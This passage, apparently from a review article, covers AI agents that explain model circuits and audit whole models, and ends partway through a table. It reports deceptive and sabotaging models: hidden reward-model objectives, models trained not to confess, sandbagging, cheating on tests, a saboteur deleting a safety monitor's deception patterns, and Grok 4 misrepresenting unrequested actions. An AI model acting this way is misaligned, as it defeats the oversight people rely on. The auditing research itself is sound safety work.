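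Haklay and colleagues compared the agent with a baseline in which the same Claude model received a fixed batch of results from the same tools and described each component in a single pass. GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published roles. The agent did about as well as the baseline, and the descriptions from both agreed with the published explanations fairly often but not consistently.

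So the thousands of experiments that Claude chose made no measurable difference. The baseline's standard experiments may already have been enough, because researchers had chosen them knowing what tends to be informative. Or the scoring may have been too coarse. It only matched each description to the closest of two to seven roles, so an agent that correctly discovered that a head ignores companies would get no extra credit.

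### Disputed labels, memory and guesswork

Haklay and colleagues spent much of their study on faults in their own test. One fault is that the published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. The literature describes an attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

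The box task has a larger problem. The published analysis describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but on 500 examples, 28 of them attended most strongly to that object less than half the time, and one did so only 2% of the time. These heads might still contribute to the task together with others, but an agent that described them differently from the published analysis was not necessarily wrong.

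A second fault is memorization. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the name circuit, without running any experiments, it listed the types of head, their roles and many of their exact positions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. A reader of the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect that Claude knew the published answers, because it never mentioned recognizing the task during its investigations, most of its descriptions did not use the published terms, and its answers were imperfect.

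Claude could also guess how a circuit worked. It did not recognize the box task, but when asked how a circuit for it would have to work, it described steps broadly similar to the published ones. Most circuits in the literature do simple things, so there are few plausible roles to choose from.

To find out how much Claude relied on its experiments, the researchers corrupted the results on the name task. They shuffled each result at random and mixed it with the original:

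(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled

The agent sees the true result when α is 0 and only noise when α is 1. Performance changed little until α reached about 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the baseline. The noise should not have mattered if Claude had only been reciting the published answer, so memory can't be the whole explanation.

The steady performance at lower noise levels is harder to interpret. If a head puts 90% of its attention on the correct name, then with α at 0.5 Claude would see about 45% on that name and about 45% on a random word. It could not tell from one prompt which was real, but over ten prompts only the correct name would keep recurring. Claude may therefore have found the pattern in the noisy results, or it may have used its memory to fill in what the noise obscured. The drop at high noise does not settle this either, because Claude was instructed to rely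 only on its experimental results, and it could have abandoned an answer it remembered when the results seemed to contradict it.

### Judging groups of heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published explanation. If two heads do the same job, giving each one the other's weights should barely change the model's output. A head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers swapped each set separately and measured the change in the model's predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which OpenAI had used in its ablation score. The distance between two heads is the average of the two results:

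distance = ½ (√JSD for the KQ swap + √JSD for the OV swap)

They then scored each way of grouping the heads. For each head, a is its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all heads. If a head is 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the next, it scores 0.75. A head in the wrong group usually gets a negative score.

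| Circuit | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 small | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| Acronyms | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Colours | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| Boxes | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.24 |

The figures for the agent and the baseline are averages over repeated runs. Both did better than random grouping but usually worse than the human researchers. The agent scored higher than the baseline on two circuits and lower on three, so this measure doesn't show an advantage from choosing experiments either.

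Memorized descriptions could not directly inflate scores on this measure, but a model that had memorized the published groups would still score well. The measure also doesn't assess the descriptions, so an agent could group the right heads together and be completely wrong about what they do. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept, and its main practical use is probably to pick the most coherent of several runs.

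### Circuits with known answers

A benchmark avoids most of these problems if its circuits are unfamiliar and their true roles are known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues released one with 84 circuits and 163 components in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026). It uses small transformers (the type of network behind language models) that other researchers had built from short programs and then retrained to make their weights more realistic. Each component's true role is known because it carries out a specific step of the program. Khan and colleagues left out the name task because agents might remember it.

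One circuit takes a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence c, x, a, the outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP layer marks each letter as "x" or not, and an attention head then averages the marks.

Khan and colleagues' agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it observes the activity, forms a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, the agent tries another, up to three in total. It then gives each component one of five tags, such as "indicator" or "aggregator", describes its role, and states what the whole circuit does.

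| Model running HyVE | Correct tags | Quality of component descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the descriptions, and the lower of their two grades counted. These grades agreed well with those of human raters.

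The tag scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, 72 of the 120 MLP layers are "mappers" and 32 of the 43 attention heads are "aggregators", so giving every component the most common tag for its type, without looking at the circuit, would score 0.64. Qwen scores barely higher than that, and even Claude scores only 0.15 higher.

The task scores have a different weakness, because an agent can often work out the task from the five examples. Khan and colleagues showed this by giving 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, without HyVE's fixed stages. Claude Code described the task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same Claude model, but it ran an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases and never loaded the subject model in four of the 31. HyVE is also instructed to trust the examples over its findings if they conflict. The score of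 0.83 is therefore not good evidence that Gemini understood the circuits.

The component descriptions are therefore the most informative measure, and the best model earned 59% of the available credit on them. In a typical partial success, Claude correctly wrote that the head that averages the marks in the "x" circuit computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the positions with an "x". If it did, the average would be close to 1 whatever the true fraction was, so the head must attend to all the earlier letters equally.

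### Why validation fails more often than hypothesis

Khan and colleagues traced the errors to the later stages of the loop. They examined 17 components in detail and rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, using a scale from 0 to 2. GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini all averaged 1.94. On the same scale, the plans for testing those hypotheses averaged 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude.

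The mistake about the averaging head shows how a plan can be inadequate. The agent proposed replacing the head's output with its average value to see whether the running fraction changed. This would test whether the head matters, but not whether it attends to every letter or only to the x's.

GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its attempts to run code ended in errors, often because it mishandled array dimensions or misused a helper function. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker. Better tools would probably fix many of the coding errors. It is less clear that they would help an agent notice that its test can't distinguish between two explanations.

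The ratings cover few components, and the human raters often disagreed about whether a plan was sound. A hypothesis can also follow from the observations and be false, so the high ratings do not mean the first guesses were mostly right. But the finding fits the rest of the record. Language models had been producing plausible descriptions since 2023, and the hard part was finding out which were wrong.

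Validation produced modest gains. Removing that stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The quality of component descriptions fell by 1 to 7 points. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Claude's task score varied by about 5 points between repeated runs on a smaller set of circuits. They are still better evidence than the comparison with the one-shot baseline that running experiments helps.

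### One attention head in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit that Llama 3 8B, a normally trained language model, uses to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". They selected ten components and ran their own interventions to work out what each one does. The published study of this circuit appeared after the models' reported training cutoffs, which makes memorization less likely.

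One of the ten is L16H1, or head 1 of layer 16. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the loop went as follows:

1. **Observation.** Claude recorded where the head attends at the final token, just before Llama gives its answer. It attended mainly to C, with some attention to the marker at the start of the text.
2. **First hypothesis.** Claude proposed that L16H1 is the main route by which C reaches the final token. Switching it off should then make Llama much less accurate.
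3. **First validation.** Claude switched the head off, and accuracy did not fall. It rejected the hypothesis.
4. **Second hypothesis.** Claude proposed that L16H1 is a backup, which matters only when two other heads that carry C, L15H3 and L15H31, are not working.
5. **Second validation.** Claude switched off all three heads. Accuracy fell well below its level with only the other two switched off, and Claude accepted the hypothesis.

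The researchers' own measurements show the same pattern:

| Heads switched off | Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| L15H3 | 74.7% |
| L15H3 and L15H31 | 41.4% |
| L15H3, L15H31 and L16H1 | 12.1% |

The attention pattern suggested the first hypothesis, and an explainer that stopped there would have been wrong. Claude needed one intervention to discover the mistake and a differently designed one to find the head's real role. HyVE's prompt includes the components the agent has already explained, which may have helped. Still, this is a small example of an agent revising its view because of an experiment it chose and ran.

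Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini, which had written the best descriptions on the benchmark, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

Gemini's main error was to treat components as important because their output resembled the answer. The researchers had deliberately included four components of this kind that Llama does not need. One is the MLP in layer 31, whose output points strongly towards the correct sum, but switching it off lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Ten components are too few to rank the models reliably, but Gemini's result is bad enough to suggest that success on small artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

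## 2025 to 2026: agents that investigate whole models

MAIA, InterpAgent and HyVE were usually given a part of a model and had to work out what it did. An auditing agent gets a whole model and has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. It may look inside the model or only prompt it, and it can succeed without explaining any neurons. Auditing requires more open-ended judgement than labelling a component, because models do many odd things and the agent has to decide which matter.

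Researchers usually grade the answers by training a flaw into a model, keeping the flaw secret from the auditor and checking whether the auditor finds it.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic first ran this kind of test on people. In March 2025 it presented a version of Claude that aimed to get high scores from its reward model, the system that rates answers during training, rather than to please its users. The researchers had taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then trained it to hide its objective when questioned. Building it took months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

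Four teams of researchers looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that had the model's weights and a sample of its training data found it. The fourth could only query the model through its public interface, and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, who co-led the work, told VentureBeat that human teams spend a few days on such audits.

The weights and the training data were always provided together, so the exercise can't show which of them made the difference. The techniques that worked also didn't all depend on the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders revealed features that were active when the model considered its objective, even on innocuous requests, but another technique needed only the model's output. The researchers made the model write the user's next message. It had learned to hide its objective only when writing as the assistant, so the messages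 it wrote as the user sometimes revealed it.

The second technique proved fragile. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model using Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The simulated user had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples from the original model, but almost never did in the replica. A sparse autoencoder did contain one feature that fired where the replica exploited a bias, for instance by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. But in the original Llama, the same feature fired mainly on technical and scientific text, and nobody tested whether an auditor would have understood what it meant. Anthropic's human auditors had an advantage because their sparse autoencoder had been trained on the documents that described the biases.

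### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* introduced three agents and tested each on planted flaws.

| Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the human exercise | 13% of single runs, 42% with many runs combined |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it |
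| Red-teaming agent | Hold hundreds of conversations and collect worrying ones | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, these tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the investigator confirmed this by questioning the model. The investigator's main weakness was sticking to early hypotheses. Anthropic therefore ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

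That gain is smaller than it might appear. If each run independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − 0.87ⁿ, which is 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. The combined system therefore did about as well as four independent runs with a perfect judge choosing among their answers. Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining agent often failed to recognize a correct finding.

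The human teams with similar access had all succeeded. The agents also had an advantage over the teams, because Anthropic had used the same hidden-objective game to develop them. In long investigations, the agents sometimes lost track of their own work, which a person would be less likely to do. But researchers can rerun an agent on the same game as often as they like, which they can't do with a person who has learned the answer.

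Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search through training data were key to winning this game. The other two agents relied much more on ordinary language-model skills. The evaluation agent wrote and ran tests, and failed mainly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The red-teaming agent produced many transcripts that a person had to read, so its score of 7 out of 10 depended partly on human work.

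### AuditBench and the value of looking inside

One hidden objective is too few to compare tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours include flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the model discusses specific legislation.

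Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then used a weaker or a stronger method to train them not to confess. Before this training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. After the stronger method, these rates fell to about 2% and 1%.

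The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the subject model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. In each investigation it wrote 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was right. The comparison covers more than 11,000 investigations, with 16 for each combination of subject model and tools.

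| Tools | Access to internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Simulated user with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without generated prompts | No | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. These techniques were useless when Haiku used them on its own, but they worked well when a second copy of Haiku wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. In the best case, the success rate rose by more than 20 percentage points without a better auditor or access to the model's internals.

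The interpretability tools helped only on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confessing. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by nearly four points on models given the stronger training. Steering towards honesty, which adds a direction to the model's activations to make it more candid, did the most harm. It often made models confess to faults they did not have, and Haiku followed these false leads.

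This comparison is somewhat unfair to interpretability. The sparse autoencoder, the activation oracle and the logit lens returned only fixed readings from 50 generic prompts, so Haiku couldn't use them to examine a suspicious reply, whereas it could give the prompt-generating tools a hint about what to try next. The results are good evidence about these tools, but weaker evidence about what an auditor could do with full access to a model's internals.

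For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Haiku found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with text completion from generated prompts, which doesn't involve looking inside the model.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. When Haiku had a text-completion tool without generated prompts, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. Another audited model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the specific tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but Haiku asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for this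 cheating. HyVE's agents had likewise designed weak tests for sensible hypotheses. A more capable auditor might close much of the gap, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available by late 2026.

### Agents that only hold conversations

Some auditing agents do not examine the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how Chowdhury, Schwettmann and others at Transluce used reinforcement learning to train investigator agents to find prompts that elicit a specified harmful behaviour. Because someone names the behaviour in advance, this task is closer to score improvement than to an open-ended audit.

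Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, has a broader scope. A person writes a seed, which is a short instruction describing a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates the results of any tools the subject model calls, and a judge model scores the conversation. Anthropic's *Petri* reports that the first release tested 14 leading models with 111 seeds and elicited deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation with misuse.

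The seeds largely determine what Petri can find. When Haiku could read Petri's 50 most worrying conversations with each model in AuditBench, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It found a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 using chat alone, but a bias towards animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The default seeds mostly offer opportunities for sabotage, and Haiku relied on Petri's conversations instead of exploring on its own.

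Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic seeds and a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for rewriting. Together, these changes cut how often Claude models remarked on being tested, with a median reduction of 47%. Some models then overlooked the better-hidden opportunities to misbehave, so making an audit more realistic can also make it less thorough.

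The auditor's simulations of coding work were still unrealistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how hard it is to distinguish Petri's conversations from real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised this realism score from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' cheating rate did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the earlier, less realistic audits.

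Petri finds patterns that nobody planted. In the January 2026 tests, xAI's Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that no one had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Anthropic found this combination more often in Grok 4 than in any other model it tested. Readers can check such a finding in the transcript, but they have no equivalent way to check for patterns that Petri missed.

### Planted flaws and real ones

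The training method affected success in AuditBench more than most of the tools did. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group best resembles a future model with a real flaw, so a success rate on planted flaws can't be taken as the chance of finding one that arose naturally.

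Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow training leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. The two may also be different kinds of flaw. Taylor, Black and colleagues studied models that deliberately underperform on tests in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Some of their detection techniques worked better on a model that probably represented itself as sandbagging, and they note that a real sandbagger might not represent itself that way.

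Natural flaws are also mixed with harmless oddities, which complicated Anthropic's own audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur got it running again by deleting the patterns the monitor used to detect deception. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing.

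Petri used about 700 seeds to produce about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly. Petri's summary reports and average scores had exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had collected the evidence against the other two. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this was lost in the overall summary and the averages because even the benign versions misbehaved in scattered ways. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues say that the averages alone would have been enough if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. The human work took less than two hours, but it required open-ended judgement about which evidence mattered.

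Neither Petri nor Bowman needed interpretability tools for this result. Of the audits described here, those tools were important only in the hidden-objective game, where auditors could also search the training data. Most of the progress seems to come from the agents' general ability to question a model and follow up on its answers. The best argument for continuing to look inside models comes from Barez and colleagues, who argue that questioning can reveal a failure without explaining its cause or how to fix it. But when Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations of ordinary behaviour, the tools that read activations added nothing beyond what the transcript provided.

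### Audits before release and after an incident

By 2026 conversational audits had become routine at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, Petri has been part of the assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since given the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that outsiders will see its results as neutral.

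*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarizes the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document in which the company describes the model's testing. It reports that the audit consisted of 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. The investigator could rewind conversations and insert words as if the model had said them, and a separate judge scored about 30 aspects of the model's behaviour.

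Anthropic uses these scores to rank its models. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called it its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. Newer models do not always score better. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour.

Interpretability has a supporting role. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its automated audits while suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested, which an auditor limited to conversation could not do. For Mythos Preview, an automated pipeline searched training transcripts for unusually strong feature activations. It found manipulation and attempts to bypass security, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the system card. In one transcript, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model proposed emptying some files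 instead of deleting them.

A search like this can find natural misbehaviour that nobody knew to look for, but its results often lack a comparison. Karvonen and colleagues, three of them at Anthropic, write that most case studies in system cards don't report what someone would have concluded from the transcript alone. They also warn about claims that a model knew it was misbehaving. In the Mythos 5 card, for example, Anthropic reports that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Such claims often imply something about why the model acted, and Karvonen and colleagues would treat the tools' evidence for that as only suggestive.

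The auditors may also share the blind spots of the models they audit. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of that model's assessment, points out that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect common assumptions. Using auditors from several companies would help, as Anthropic did in its published Petri comparisons, with two auditor models and three judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

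Investigators have also used agents after something has gone wrong. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents took part in a hack. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. According to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence and had OpenAI raise its usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute. METR delegated much of this analysis to agents, which it described in its report as often unreliable.

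## Whether the results form one trend

In May 2023, Bills and colleagues predicted that their method would improve along with AI, because more capable assistants would write better explanations. Some later scores are much higher than the 2023 average of 0.151. But almost every later study changed what the AI had to explain and how researchers graded the explanations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) shows the problem. The study, from the interpretability company Goodfire, went back to explaining single neurons. Research agents ran experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a recent open model, and described the neurons in plain language. A judge model that read a description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, so a label as broad as "bridges" would also do well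 for a neuron that fires only on the Golden Gate Bridge.

In another test, Tigges and colleagues switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations with predictions made from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. OpenAI's ablation score was similar but covered all activations and did not adjust for how much damage was repairable. Neither of Goodfire's numbers can therefore be compared directly with 0.151.

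### The main results side by side

The table groups results by the part of the model that the AI explained. The last column lists what changed from the row above.

| Date and study | Subject and unit | Explainer | Scoring method | Result | People's result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, neurons | GPT-4 | Simulation score, GPT-4 as simulator | 0.151 | Higher, but still poor | – |
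| Oct 2024, Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | Trained GPT-4o-mini, best of 25 | Simulation score, trained simulator | 0.61 | 0.55 | Subject, texts, explainer, simulator |
| The same | The same | The same | Simulation score, prompted simulator | 0.38 | 0.34 | Simulator |
| Nov 2026, Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, neurons | Research agents | Predicting whether a neuron fires, against random text | 95% | – | Subject, texts, explainer, score |
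| Apr 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues | Artificial image neurons | GPT-4V with tools | People pick the better of two descriptions | Picked 53% of the time | Picked 47% of the time | Everything |
| Oct 2024, Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, features | Llama 3.1 70B | Fuzzing | 0.76 | 0.75 | Everything |
| 2026, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando | Gemma 2, features | Claude 4 Sonnet, up to four revisions | How often a revised label ranks first | 83.3% | – | Explainer, score |
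| May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models, whole activations | Trained copy of the subject | Variance explained | 0.6–0.8 | – | Everything |
| Mar 2026, Haklay and colleagues | GPT-2 small, name circuit | Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent | Silhouette score | 0.03 | 0.21 | Everything |
| June 2026, Khan and colleagues | Small transformers, circuit components | Gemini 3.1 Pro as an agent | Grade for descriptions | 0.59 | – | Subject, explainer, score |
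| July 2025, Anthropic | Claude with a hidden objective, whole model | Anthropic's investigator agents | Finding the objective | 13% of single runs, 42% combined | 3 of 4 teams | Everything |
| 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues | Versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whole models | Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent | Finding the planted flaw in ten guesses | 58% with the best tool | – | Subject, flaws, explainer, score |

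Only one pair of neighbouring rows differs in a single respect, and there it was the simulator that changed, not the explainer.

The numbers also have different baselines. A useless explanation scores about 0 on simulation and about 0.5 on fuzzing. In Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's comparison, a revised label would rank first about 80% of the time even if revision achieved nothing, so their 83.3% is one of the weakest results in the table despite being the second-highest percentage.

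A grader can also score well on fuzzing without using the explanation. Chen examined fuzzing tests stored by Neuronpedia, a public database of features, for 500 features of a small GPT-2 model. In 91% of the activating examples, the token with the highest activation was exactly in the middle of the excerpt. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked would score 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the language models that did the grading. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and under a more cautious assumption the rule scores 0.88. Chen found no sign that the language models relied on this shortcut, though very few examples could have revealed it. The score alone is therefore not evidence that the labels are good, though they may be.

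### Extending a line through two scores

The simulation scores for neurons are the only ones in the table that look like a series. Anyone who wanted a forecast could draw a straight line through them. If the score was s₀ at date t₀ and s₁ at date t₁, the line reaches 1 at

t = t₁ + (t₁ − t₀) × (1 − s₁) / (s₁ − s₀)

OpenAI published its results on 9 May 2023, and Choi and colleagues published theirs 533 days later, on 23 October 2024. A straight line through their scores of 0.151 and 0.61 would reach a perfect score of 1 after another 453 days, in January 2026. If the prompted simulator's score of 0.38 replaces 0.61, the line would take 1,443 days to reach 1, in October 2028. The two forecasts are almost three years apart, although they concern the same descriptions of the same neurons.

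Other choices that seem just as reasonable change the date again. One could extrapolate the square of the correlation instead, which is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for. One could also start from the 0.718 that, according to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI reached in 2023 by searching for directions that are easy to explain.

| Score in May 2023 | Score in October 2024 | Result of extending the line |
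|---|---|---|
| 0.151 | 0.61, trained simulator | Reaches 1 in January 2026 |
| 0.151 | 0.38, prompted simulator | Reaches 1 in October 2028 |
| 0.151 squared, or 0.023 | 0.61 squared, or 0.372 | Reaches 1 in June 2027 |
| 0.718, searched directions | 0.61, trained simulator | Falls to 0 in January 2033 |

January 2026 has passed, but the later results in the table used other tests, so they can't confirm or refute the first forecast.

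None of these dates is meaningful, partly because the subject models and test texts differ. Half of OpenAI's scoring texts activated the neuron strongly, compared with four-fifths of those that Choi and colleagues used to rank descriptions. When Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's format for the examples, with an explainer they had not trained, the scores were lower than with their own format but still above 0.151. They said the subject model and the texts might explain the remaining difference.

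The human scores support the same conclusion. OpenAI's contractors did poorly in 2023, and a single expert averaged 0.55 in 2024. People did not become much better at describing neurons in those 17 months. The expert was probably more skilled than the contractors and could revise each description against the score, but some of the rise must come from the new setup, which also benefited the machine's descriptions.

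Chen measured how much the choice of texts can matter when the labels stay the same. A commercial model called Jev predicted the activations of 49 features from existing labels. It scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts and 0.331 on excerpts cut at random positions from ordinary web text. The excerpts also differed in length and in the proportion that activated the feature, so the centred peaks may not explain the whole drop. The exact cause hardly matters for judging a trend, because changing only the texts moved the average score by about 0.15, as much as OpenAI's entire 2023 score.

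### Why a perfect score may be out of reach

Extending the trend in a straight line also means assuming that an average score of 1 is possible. Suppose the best short description of a neuron accounts for half of the variation in its activations. Even a perfect simulator would then reach a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71. If the simulator's predictions correlate at 0.8 with what the description implies, and its errors are unrelated to the rest of the neuron's activity, the score falls to 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.57, and a better explainer couldn't raise it.

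Polysemantic neurons may be like this. A short description leaves out some of what they respond to, and a description that covers everything may be too long to be useful. Bills and colleagues also raised the possibility that a neuron stands for a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Nobody knows the true ceiling for any of the models in the table. The ceiling in Choi and colleagues' curve was only the limit for one explainer as it took more samples.

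Even a simulation score of 1 would leave part of a neuron unexplained, because the score covers only what makes the neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the name refers to the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description in Choi and colleagues' 2024 database does not mention John, because the explainer saw only the texts that activated the neuron, not its effect on the output.

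### Changing only the explainer

A fairer test of OpenAI's prediction gives different explainers the same job within one study. These comparisons are often too small to separate the better models. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's revised labels ranked first on 83.3% of 60 features with Claude 4 Sonnet and on 79.2% of 300 features with Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a rate p measured on n features, a standard 95% interval is

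[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For Claude this gives 72% to 91%, and Gemini's rate is well inside that range. Gemini's own interval is 74% to 83%. The gap between the two rates is 4.1 percentage points, and its standard error is

√( 0.833 × 0.167/60 + 0.792 × 0.208/300 ) = 0.054, or 5.4 points

The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 6-point advantage for Gemini to a 15-point advantage for Claude. The study would have needed about 1,400 features for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 4.1 points. Both intervals also include 80%, the rate expected if revision made no difference.

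GPT-4o mini's rate of 63.5% on 1,600 features is clearly lower than Gemini's. The results are evidence that a weak model revises labels worse than a strong one, but not that Claude was better than Gemini.

The labelling studies show the same flattening. Paulo and colleagues' scores stopped rising beyond Llama 3.1 70B, and GPT-4's small advantage over GPT-3.5 disappeared when a replication used a clearer prompt. The explainers may have reached the highest scores the test allows while still having room to improve at the task.

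Capability seems to matter more when the AI has to run experiments. On Khan and colleagues' circuits, the three leading models scored roughly twice as high for their component descriptions as Qwen3-Coder-30B, a much smaller open model. Qwen's code ran without errors more often than GPT-5.4's, so failed code does not explain the gap. This result comes from one benchmark with one weak model, but it fits OpenAI's 2023 prediction better than most of the labelling results do.

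A more capable explainer can do worse if it is a poor match for the subject. When Li and colleagues trained explainers to read activations directly, Llama 3.1 70B described the whole activations of Llama 3.1 8B less accurately than the 8B model itself did. For such methods, switching to a newer and larger explainer would not automatically bring the improvement that OpenAI expected.

### Separating the sources of improvement

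Several studies changed one part of the process and kept most of the rest fixed. Together they give a rough idea of where the gains came from, but the gains can't be added up because the studies used different scores.

| Source of the gain | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
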